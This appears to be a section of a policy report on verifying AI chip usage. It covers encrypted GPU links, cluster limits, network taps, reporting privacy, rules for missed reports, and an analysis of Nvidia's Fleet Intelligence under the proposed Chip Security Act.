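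Nvidia's GPUs already encrypt some of these links when they run in confidential mode, and each generation encrypts more of them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the change from Hopper (the H100's generation) to Blackwell.

| System, in confidential mode | Host to GPU | GPU to GPU over NVLink | GPUs in one protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
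| Hopper | Encrypted | Not encrypted | 8 |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300 servers) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Up to 8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 |

The encryption also protects against replay, because both ends of a link count the messages and a repeated message no longer matches the receiver's count.

Software support for Blackwell arrived later than the hardware. In August 2025, release notes from Nvidia (2025) listed confidential mode on the B200 only for single GPUs. In the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that it worked on eight B200s with a newer driver. Confidential mode slows output only modestly. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a reduction of between 1% and 7.5% for a large language model on B300 hardware.

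Many of the largest AI clusters use racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processors as hosts. In a comparison of its processors, Nvidia lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace and supported on its successor, Vera. According to the confidential-computing company Super Protocol (2026), Nvidia announced an alternative for existing Grace Blackwell systems, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026. This alternative requires customers to build and secure the host's operating system themselves.

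Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, according to VentureBeat. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises that the rack will run nearly as fast as an unencrypted one. A run on 10,000 GPUs would still need about 139 of these racks, and the traffic between them would need its own encryption.

None of this gives a regulator a list of a cluster's members, because the customer's software decides which GPUs to connect. The closest existing feature seems to be the optional field for switch connections in Nvidia's attestation verdict.

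In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed extending attestation from single devices to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls. Aarne said much of the technology exists but nobody has standardised it, so governments can't yet require it or refer to it in an agreement.

### Fixed groups and adjustable limits

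Once chips can recognise each other, a regulator could also limit how many of them train together. O'Gara and colleagues compare two ways to do this.

Chips in a fixed group, or pod, can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Nobody needs to send the pod commands over a network, so there are no commands for an attacker to forge. But fixed groups make it difficult to replace broken parts. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, more than eight times a day. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Not every interruption required a new chip, but a group that could never change its members would gradually shrink. Any secure procedure for replacing members brings back the need to authenticate commands.

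With an adjustable limit, each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and blocks connections to more than a set number of them. The regulator can change that number to suit what the operator is allowed to do.

The limit should count every chip on the declared list. A limit on direct partners alone wouldn't restrict the size of the cluster, because chips can pass gradients around a ring, where each chip needs only two partners whether the ring has four chips or 4,000.

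O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could broadcast false commands to raise the limit. The regulator's signature prevents forgery, but an operator could still misuse genuine commands. If the regulator raised the limit from 64 chips to 1,024 for an approved project and later lowered it again, the operator could block the second command, or accept it and then replay the first.

As with licences, a device number and a rising serial number would prevent replay. Each command should also contain an expiry date. When a higher limit expires, the chip should return to the lower one unless it has received a renewal, so that blocking messages would only hurt the operator.

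Petrie and Aarne propose requiring signatures from several parties for changes to the rules themselves. If any three of five could approve a change, one stolen key wouldn't be enough to remove a limit, and one government couldn't disable another's chips. Short expiry periods make new rules take effect sooner but require more frequent renewals. In an isolated data centre, renewals could arrive through a data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction.

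O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether limits can be remotely adjustable without becoming easy to bypass, even for attackers with moderate resources.

### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

Rival states may not trust any chip the other side could have influenced. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. It is a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk.

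Cankaya's draft assumes that the operator is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and that the verifier is an equally capable government that would like to steal the operator's models and data. Both are covert adversaries, meaning that they want to avoid being caught. Cankaya tries to identify every forward pass (a single run of data through a model) rather than just count operations, because a total reveals little about what the model was used for.

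The system records evidence first and examines a small part of it later:

1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers.
2. The taps hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data, and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the taps aren't leaking anything else.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must provide the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
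4. Three separate computer systems repeat the claimed work. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
5. If all three agree, they release a short verdict.

Repeating AI work takes fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted device therefore gives a fast, untrusted chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed output. Without that output, the untrusted chip can't fake a match.

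The sample can be small. If a fraction p of the records is false and every check on a false record exposes it, n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 1,000 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one false record, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. If the operator has falsified 10% of the records, 30 checks have about a 96% chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

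Sampling can't find work that isn't in the records. If the taps surround all four chips in the earlier example, D's messages to the others never cross a tap. But an inspector would know D was inside, so the operator would have to account for its time. If the operator claimed D had served customers, that traffic would have to appear in the records, and the three systems would have to be able to reproduce it.

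Training is harder to monitor this way than everyday use. A group of a few hundred chips can serve customers on its own, and the requests and answers are small. For training, the taps must either surround the entire cluster or record the gradients exchanged inside it, which amount to far more data.

The operator might also smuggle data past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that keeping such hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That would probably be enough to prevent hidden training, because sending 20 gigabytes of gradients once at 1,000 bits a second would take about five years. Hidden use of a finished model would be harder to prevent, because text is much smaller than gradients.

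### Open engineering questions

Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections, and it leaves several engineering problems unsolved:

- **Explaining the traffic.** Nobody has established what all the traffic leaving an AI data centre consists of. Anything the three systems can't reproduce could contain a hidden message.
- **Cleaning the traffic.** Packet headers and timing can also carry hidden messages. Researchers have built a device that removes them on a programmable switch, but not yet one with fixed circuits that would be harder to tamper with.
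- **Tapping fast links.** It isn't clear whether a simple optical splitter works reliably at the speeds used between AI chips. The answer determines whether taps on those links could be cheap and quick to install.
- **Exact repetition.** AI chips can add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results. Cankaya argues that recording details such as the software version and the number of requests processed together solves this, but the existing demonstration isn't optimised for speed.
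- **Faults.** A failed match could mean cheating, a software bug or a random memory error. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

The taps also need a secure power supply and a way to raise an alarm that the operator can't suppress. The aim is to build the system from existing parts within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. Both the schedule and the cost target seem optimistic with this many open questions.

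### Interlocks compared with taps

Baker and colleagues put flexHEG in the same category as network taps because both can intercept data between chips. Unlike a tap, which only records the data that passes, flexHEG's interlock holds the encryption keys and can refuse a connection.

| | flexHEG with interlocks | Taps and repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| **What the verifier must trust** | The guarantee processor, its enclosure and its keys | Its own computers, the splitters and one-way links it has inspected, and the physical security of the site |
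| **What must be added** | A new network card or chip, and an enclosure, for each chip or group of chips | Taps, an isolated set of computers, and shielding against hidden signals |
| **What it shows** | The members of the cluster and their total | What a sample of the work was |
| **What it can miss** | Work that enters through a compromised chip | Work that never crosses a tap, and false records outside the sample |

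Interlocks are better for counting the operations in a training run, since they establish which chips took part and add up the work as it happens. They would suit a domestic regulator that has the manufacturer's cooperation. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if integration is straightforward, and longer if chip designers have to build the parts into their chips.

Rival states have more reason to prefer taps, which don't require them to agree on a trusted chip. The two designs could also compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, if a compromised chip secretly connected two clusters, its traffic would still have to cross a cable, and a tap on that cable would record it.

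Neither design can find a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues leave that to their non-technical approaches, such as national intelligence.

### Training over several sites

Both designs are harder to apply when a training run spans multiple sites. O'Gara and colleagues report strong interest among AI developers in training one model across several distant clusters, possibly in different countries.

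Suppose three sites each do 4 × 10²⁴ operations on the same model. The run totals 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A regulator that sees only one site would have no reason to object, because each site is below the threshold.

Slow connections between sites used to make training across them impractical, but newer training methods need less communication. Two sites that exchange 20 gigabytes after every step produce traffic that is hard to overlook, but exchanging the same amount once every 500 steps cuts the average traffic by a factor of 500 and makes it look much more like ordinary file transfers. Grouping chips into fixed sets with slow outside connections therefore restricts training less than the designers intended. Petrie and Aarne's suggestion to delay outside data by a few seconds has the same weakness, since the delay would slow chips that exchange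 gradients constantly but hardly affect sites that do so once an hour.

Interlocks could still count the whole run if every site had them, because data sent from one site to another would carry a list of its sources and their counts. If one site had no interlocks, its contribution would arrive as unexplained outside data. With taps, the verifier would need access to the records at every site, some of which may be in countries that haven't agreed to any monitoring.

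## Eavesdropping on reports and blocking them

An adversary can read a chip's reports or stop them from arriving without forging anything. Encryption prevents most of the reading. But no protocol can deliver a message over an unplugged cable, so a verifier also needs a rule for what to do when a report doesn't arrive.

### What the reports give away

A competitor who could read an operator's daily reports would learn how many AI chips the operator had, where they were and how heavily they were used. A jump in utilisation from 40% to 95% across 20,000 chips on one day would probably mean that a training run had started. Detailed telemetry reveals more. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that finds concealed training, and an eavesdropper with the same readings could presumably build one too. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*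 (2026) warns that monitoring could also leak model architectures, training data or application logic.

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of how an operator uses its chips more sensitive than declarations of which chips it owns, because declarations of use could include model weights and algorithms. An enemy might use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. Hoefer is more worried about location and argues that tracking where chips are could reveal sensitive sites to the world.

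### What encryption leaves visible

TLS hides a message's contents, but anyone along the route can still see its timing, size and destination. If 100,000 chips each open a connection to the regulator once a day, a network provider can count the connections and learn the size of the fleet. If chips also report whenever they restart, a burst of 10,000 reports suggests that a cluster of that size has begun a new job. Regular traffic to the regulator's address also reveals that the building contains regulated chips.

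The usual defence is to send messages of a fixed size on a fixed schedule. A gateway could send 150,000 messages of 4 kilobytes every hour, whether the site had 100,000 chips or 140,000, and fill the unused ones with encrypted padding. This would use less than 1.5 megabits a second of bandwidth.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed schedule for a different purpose, to stop an operator from smuggling results out of a data centre in the timing of its traffic. In its analysis, a link of 100 gigabits a second can carry about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in 10 milliseconds, so even if a device releases packets only at 10-millisecond intervals, the number in each batch can convey about 19 bits. The order of packets from different connections can convey far more. The scheme therefore also fixes the number of packets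 per connection and their order, which leaves mainly the opening and closing of connections visible.

With a fixed hourly schedule, the verifier learns of changes up to an hour late, and the operator knows when each report is due. This matters little if reports give a running total of compute use, but if they give a snapshot of utilisation, the operator could pause undeclared work just before each one.

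Location checks can't use this defence because a landmark needs an immediate answer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip could delay its answer just enough that the measurement only just confirmed it was in the permitted region. Alternatively, the chip could contact the landmark anonymously, measure the delay itself and sign a statement that it was in the permitted region. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's own timing.

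### Telling the verifier less

Padding protects the operator from outsiders, but the operator may also want to keep information from the verifier, especially if the verifier is a foreign state. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

Rounding the figures is the simplest approach, but the errors can add up. Suppose each chip does 6.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day and rounds its daily figure down to the nearest 10¹⁹, reporting 6 × 10¹⁹. Across 100,000 chips, the reports omit 9 × 10²³ operations a day, so after 12 days the omitted total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If each chip instead rounds its running total down to the nearest 10¹⁹, the fleet's total error stays below 10²⁴ however long the run lasts.

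A chip could also answer only whether a total is below a limit. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the chips combine their signed records of work and release a statement such as "K was produced with less than L FLOP". The chips have to add up their totals before they answer, because three sites that each report less than 10²⁵ FLOP could together have used almost 3 × 10²⁵. The parties also have to fix the limit beforehand. If the verifier could choose a new limit for every question, it could halve the possible range each time and locate the total to within a millionth of the original range after 20 questions.

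A yes-or-no answer also hides errors that a regulator might have noticed in the raw figures, such as an operation count that doesn't fit the memory traffic. To allow a later check, the chip could sign a hash of the raw figures along with its answer, and the operator would have to produce those figures on request. The hash should also cover a secret random number, so that the regulator can't recover the figures by hashing every plausible set until one matches.

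More complex checks can run inside a TEE that releases only the result. Baker and colleagues explain that both sides can read the program in advance, and that a bare "pass" or "fail" can leak little secret information. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic. But Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a TEE can't protect data that the approved program itself sends elsewhere, and that the pattern of memory accesses stays visible even when the memory is encrypted. The hardware also has flaws. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technology.

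With this method, the verifier learns only the results of the checks written into the program. For claims too vague for a program to check, such as whether a model is safe, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests letting the verifier's representative read the records in a supervised room and leave with only what they can remember.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a TEE to do the calculation correctly. Gloria Z notes that proving a particular model produced an output slows the model by several orders of magnitude, and Cankaya's draft on low-trust verification treats such proofs as a backup plan in case they mature. Proving that a list of signed totals adds up to less than 10²⁵ takes far less computation and seems more practical. The proof would not show whether the meters had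 counted correctly.

The verifier can also limit what it keeps. O'Gara and colleagues recommend disclosing only narrowly specified data to as few people as possible, and warn that an agency holding such data would become a target. If a regulator deleted raw reports after 90 days, a thief could steal at most 90 days of data. But if someone discovered six months later that a firmware version had undercounted, the regulator couldn't correct the older figures. The regulator could avoid most of this problem by keeping hashes of the reports while the operator stores the originals.

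### Three rules for silence

An operator's refusal, a broken cable and an attack on the regulator's servers all look the same to the regulator, because in each case no report arrives. A running total will show how much work the chip did during the gap, but only if the chip reports again. Until then, the regulator can tolerate the gap, investigate it or restrict the chip.

Suppose 100,000 chips each miss 0.1% of their daily checks, independently of one another. About 100 chips would miss a check each day. A given chip has a one-in-a-million chance of missing two checks in a row, so among all 100,000, a second consecutive miss would happen about once every ten days. A third consecutive miss would happen about once every 27 years.

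| Rule | False alarms in this example | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate silence | None | An operator can go silent whenever it has something to hide |
| Investigate after two misses | About 37 a year | An operator has to keep reporting or have an explanation ready |
| Restrict the chip after one miss | About 100 chips a day | An operator pays for reliable connections, but its rivals gain a reason to block them |

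These figures are far too optimistic if the misses aren't independent. Suppose all 100,000 chips share one internet connection, which fails for two days once every 2,000 days. Each chip still misses 0.1% of its checks, but in each outage all 100,000 chips miss two in a row. On average, 50 chips a day miss a second check in a row, 500 times as many as with independent misses.

Misses by the same chip are also related, since a broken chip sends no reports until someone fixes it. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need about 1.2 replacements a day. If each took at least two days, replacements alone would cause 12 times as many second misses as the independent calculation predicts. Briefer faults are much more common. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's training of Llama 3 that 200,000 GPUs would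 have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

A regulator should treat a site-wide outage as one event and look at which chips are missing. A broken cable is the likely cause if 10,000 chips stop reporting together and other customers of the same network provider also lose their connections, but it is much less likely if the same 40 chips repeatedly stop reporting while neighbouring chips continue. An operator could also cut a site's connection deliberately to hide the removal of a few chips, so the first check after an outage should include every chip at the site.

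### Investigating a silent chip

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous signs in escalating steps: asking for an explanation, conducting a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks, and finally pausing clusters or imposing partial penalties. The video inspections that IAPS suggests when a delay check gives a suspicious result could be an early step. The auditor can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, which makes it harder to substitute recorded or AI-generated video.

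IAPS also proposes having the operator send a chip with a given serial number to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it unlikely that the chip came from another country. A chip that isn't reporting seems a good candidate for such a request, since the operator says it isn't working. IAPS warns that an operator might put the right serial number on a different chip. Switching the chip on and requesting a signed report would expose this, but a chip that really is broken may not be able to sign one.

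At $3,000 per inspection, a cost derived from IAPS's figures, inspecting 37 false alarms a year would cost about $110,000. The 450 alarms from chip replacements would cost $1.35 million if each required its own visit, but asking for repair records first would probably resolve most of them without one.

### Restricting the chip

Under the strictest rule, a chip stops or slows down unless it regularly receives fresh permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because a chip's owner can block any "stop" signal. Under this rule, blocking messages can only reduce the operator's computing power.

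Stopping chips that miss checks also hurts honest operators whose connections fail. If a chip stopped after one missed check, a run on 16,000 chips would lose about 16 chips a day in the example with independent failures. Llama 3's training run, which was about that size, already had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day.

A grace period makes such stops much rarer. The multi-day licences in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would provide one, and Petrie's earlier design would let a chip store several licences in advance. The right length depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. A week suits export controls much better than a limit on training runs. A smuggled chip would run for only about 0.4% of a five-year working life before stopping, but 100,000 chips that each do 6.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day would do 4.8 × 10²⁵ in a week, almost five times the EU's threshold.

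If a chip has to reach a landmark to keep working, the landmark's owner can disable the chip by not answering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests making requests anonymous so that an owner can't single out one chip, though an owner could still refuse all anonymous requests. It also suggests accepting landmarks run by several states. A chip that loses permission could also fall back to a basic mode that always allows small clusters or approved models. This would be gentler than switching the chip off, but the regulator couldn't reliably force operators to install later corrections to that mode.

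### Attacks on the verifier's servers

In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a server with so much traffic that it can't answer genuine requests. An operator benefits from one if the regulator tolerates missing reports. If missing reports lead to restrictions on the chips, the operator's competitors or a hostile state may benefit.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend many well-protected landmarks that repeat their measurements. For ordinary compute reports, a chip could pass its check by reaching any one of several servers. If five servers were each unavailable 1% of the time, independently, all five would be unavailable for one check in 10 billion. Servers in the same company's data centres wouldn't fail independently, so the regulator should spread them over several providers.

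IAPS estimates that such a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, far more than its estimate of under $1 million over several years for a delay-based system. At the higher price, location checks would cost at least as much as its proposed inspections of a million chips.

Sending each report to two separate bodies, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, would also help settle disputes. If only the auditor received a report, the operator hadn't refused to send it. Both bodies should return signed receipts so that an honest operator can prove delivery.

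### Sites without an internet connection

A data centre that its operator has cut off from outside networks for security never sends reports over them. One solution is a data diode that only lets data out. The verifier can't send a nonce through the diode, so the chips have to date their reports with a protected clock or with epoch markers that someone carries in. The diode also rules out location checks over the link, since those require timing a round trip.

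Keeping the messages very small can ease the operator's worry that the link could leak a model. A daily message could contain the site's total and one hash covering all the individual reports, and an inspector could examine the reports themselves later. At 4 kilobytes a day, sending 20 gigabytes of model weights would take almost 14,000 years.

Inspectors could also collect the reports themselves. They would bring fresh nonces and have the chips sign their running totals, which would include all the work since the last visit. But with monthly visits, a site with 100,000 chips could do 2 × 10²⁶ operations, about 20 times the EU's threshold, before anyone outside knew.

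The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism, so a disconnected site might be able to comply without answering pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that an operator with enough warning could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Predictable visits are less of a problem when inspectors come to read running totals, because the operator can't reduce a properly protected total beforehand.

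Restriction can work at these sites too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes delivering licences on physical media, so an inspector could collect the old totals and bring the next month's licences on the same visit.

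## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Most designs for verifying AI chips exist only as papers, drafts or small tests, but Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia service that monitors data-centre GPUs over the internet, already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as an optional tool for finding overheated, faulty or idle GPUs, and gave it a second purpose on 30 November 2026. Some cloud companies outside the United States will have to use it to show US officials which chips they have and where those chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

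The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sold abroad. Fleet Intelligence is an obvious candidate for that mechanism on Nvidia's chips, so it matters how well its reports would withstand attacks by a dishonest operator.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

The operator installs a small program, called the agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent collects data from the server and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays it on a dashboard. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. The agent only reads data and can't change the server's settings.

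To enrol a server, the operator obtains a token from Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the agent exchanges this token for login credentials over an encrypted connection. It also receives the addresses it will use to send data and fetch nonces. By default, it then reports once a minute on utilisation, power, temperature, errors, the state of the links between GPUs, and details of the server.

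The agent also runs an integrity check, in which the GPU signs an attestation report and Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day by default, and the operator can request one at any time. According to Nvidia's *Configuration* guide, the operator can shorten the interval to five minutes or turn the check off.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs can sign evidence for the integrity check. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide, the check works only when the GPU is not in confidential mode.

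Both restrictions create gaps. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so Fleet Intelligence receives no signed evidence from them, even though an H100 can sign attestation reports in confidential mode. On Blackwell, an operator whose customers want confidential computing has a legitimate reason to run GPUs in the mode where the check doesn't work, and a dishonest operator could give the same reason.

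### What the GPU signs and what the host reports

The GPU signs only a small part of what Nvidia receives. The table combines Nvidia's guides with the agent's code as of April 2026:

| Data | Where it comes from | Signed by the GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware measurements and nonce | The GPU's security hardware | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Utilisation, power, temperature and errors | The GPU, through the driver and other software on the host | No |
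| Machine identifier and host name | The host's operating system | No |
| Network provider | A lookup of the server's public internet address | No |
| Compute zone (the site's name) | The operator | No |

Nvidia's *Architecture* page traces a utilisation reading from the GPU through the driver, a management library and a monitoring service to the agent. The agent then exports its data from a database on the host, according to the Go documentation for *healthexporter* on pkg.go.dev. The operator administers every part of this route after the GPU and could change the reading at any of those parts.

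Customers can read the agent's published source code to confirm that it doesn't collect model weights or prompts. But an operator can also modify the code and run its own version, so a regulator can't assume that a report came from the original agent. Nvidia's documentation describes no check that the agent is unmodified, and the login credentials show which customer sent a report but not which program produced it.

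The agent also has an offline mode that writes the telemetry to ordinary files, for servers without network access. An isolated data centre could hand these files to an inspector, but the readings would have no signature for the inspector to check.

### How Nvidia estimates location

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses server telemetry and communications latency to assess whether chips are where they should be. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained the precise method. Nvidia also has not published the number of landmarks, the typical error or the results of any test against a dishonest operator.

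The public documentation contains two kinds of information about location, and both are weak. The first is the compute zone, a label for a group of machines at the same site or in the same country. In an early version, customers assigned machines to zones on the dashboard. Now the operator gives the label to the agent during enrolment, and a server without one appears as "Unassigned", according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide. After Nvidia announced the service, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* took these zones to mean that the software can detect where a GPU is, but the labels don't show this.

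The second is the server's public internet address. pkg.go.dev's *machineinfo* (2026) lists a function that uses this address to look up the network provider. The agent's ordinary proxy setting is enough to defeat this lookup.

Neither the agent's list of components nor its published data types include a measurement of signal delay for location, but the code may have inherited one. Nvidia built the agent on GPUd, an open-source monitoring program, and pkg.go.dev's *gpud* (2026) lists packages that measure the delay to servers around the world. In the 2024 version, pkg.go.dev's *latency* (2024), the GPU's own host measures and records the delay. Nvidia hasn't said whether Fleet Intelligence uses this code. If it does, a dishonest host could report any delay it liked, such as 3 ms to a server in Kuala Lumpur when the host is in Shenzhen.

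Nvidia's servers could instead time the agent's messages. But this would only put an upper limit on the distance to the host or proxy that answers, as a timed TLS handshake would.

The integrity check produces an answer that only the GPU could give, but apparently no one could usefully time that answer. In the April 2026 code, the agent stores the signed evidence and includes it in a later export. Exports happen once a minute by default, which is far too slow for a location check.

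### Whether location is tied to the GPU's identity

Nothing in the published design connects a GPU's location to its signed identity. pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026) shows that each piece of evidence in the April code contains the GPU's architecture, its certificate, the signed evidence itself, the nonce and three version numbers, but has no field for a location. pkg.go.dev's *collector* (2026) shows that the agent puts this evidence in a larger record with the machine's details, metrics and events. The GPU's signature doesn't cover the rest of that record. Later versions of the agent no longer contain these packages, so Nvidia may have changed the arrangement.

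Suppose an operator enrols a Blackwell server in Kuala Lumpur, ships it to Shenzhen, keeps the old compute zone label and routes its traffic through Malaysia. The GPU still signs Nvidia's nonce correctly, and the integrity check still passes. The internet address and the zone label both indicate Malaysia. None of the data described in the public documentation would reveal the move.

Nvidia's cloud service could still detect it with an unpublished method. Nvidia may be withholding some details deliberately, since smugglers would read them too. But outsiders can't assess the method without those details, and a location check based on the speed of light doesn't need to be secret to work.

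### Protection against each threat

The ratings below assume that the operator may be dishonest and that nobody has copied the GPU's attestation key. "Not disclosed" means the answer depends on something Nvidia hasn't published.

| Threat | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Partly defended | Encryption hides the contents from outsiders, but not the timing or destination of messages |
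| Alteration | Partly defended | A change to signed evidence would be detectable, but the operator can change telemetry before it leaves the host |
| Replay | Partly defended | Nvidia's nonce exposes old evidence, but the GPU doesn't sign or date the telemetry |
| Omission | Not defended | The operator decides which servers to enrol and can turn off several kinds of data |
| Relay | Partly defended | The certificate shows which GPU answered, but not where it was |
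| Substitution | Not defended | The operator can present one machine's evidence under another machine's name or zone |
| Delay | Not disclosed | The effect depends on how Nvidia uses signal delay |
| Blocking | Not disclosed | Nvidia hasn't said what it does about GPUs that stop reporting |

Fleet Intelligence protects against replay better than some other services do, because the nonce comes from Nvidia, not from software the operator controls. Nvidia's attestation software also has a specific error for a wrong nonce. Hopper GPUs send no signed evidence, so their ratings for alteration, replay and relay should all be "not defended".

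Nvidia could greatly improve the rating for omission without changing the agent. The company knows which GPUs it sold and to whom, so it could compare its sales records with the certificates it receives and ask about any GPU that is missing. It hasn't said whether it does this.

### The requirement for overseas cloud providers

Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the new rule applies to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. These companies will use Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence tool during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

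Making the tool compulsory addresses one weakness of the 2025 version, since smugglers are unlikely to volunteer to be monitored. Nvidia can also put commercial pressure on companies that refuse. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. But Nvidia hasn't given a timetable or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed any penalties.

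The requirement will probably work best on established companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A shell company that plans to disappear could choose not to install the agent, and it may not count as a cloud provider.

By the estimate that Tavenner cites, the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 was more than four times the 100,000 GPUs being monitored. The 100,000 total doesn't show how many of the monitored GPUs are Hopper chips, which can't sign evidence for the service, or how many are in countries where smuggling is likely.

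Fleet Intelligence doesn't show who rents a GPU either. The Commerce Department addressed that separately with remote access rules, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Act in March 2026, and Rehman quotes its main provisions. Within one year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

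The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. Rehman counts about four options, including location checks by ping and periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. One is enough, and the Commerce Department chooses which. The Act therefore might not lead to location tracking. If the department decided that audits were sufficient, chips could comply without sending any messages.

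The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the techniques must be feasible on the day the Act becomes law. A literal reading of the second condition could prevent the department from using this provision to require a better method finished the following year, such as distance bounding in the GPU's firmware.

Fleet Intelligence would fit the definition, since it is a software mechanism. It probably allows "reliable verification" if the operator is honest, but nothing in the public record suggests that it does if the operator edits the agent's data.

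### Status in Congress

Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster sponsor the Act in the House. By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, along with two other measures on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

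Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, announced his support for the measures on 3 December. Eastland describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and says that they changed little during the negotiations. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or held a final vote. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act is likely to become law. If it is enacted in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

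### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters of the Act treat the technology as ready. Eastland quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as wanting every chip leaving the United States to carry a tag that shows which country it goes to. The CAIS Action Fund and AI Frontiers present ping-based checks as practical.

The H100 demonstrations support part of this, but working with a cooperative operator is much easier than what Warren describes. The largest deployed system, as published, doesn't tie location to the chip that signs.

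The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, takes the opposite view. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's opinion piece in Townhall, quotes the association's warning that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

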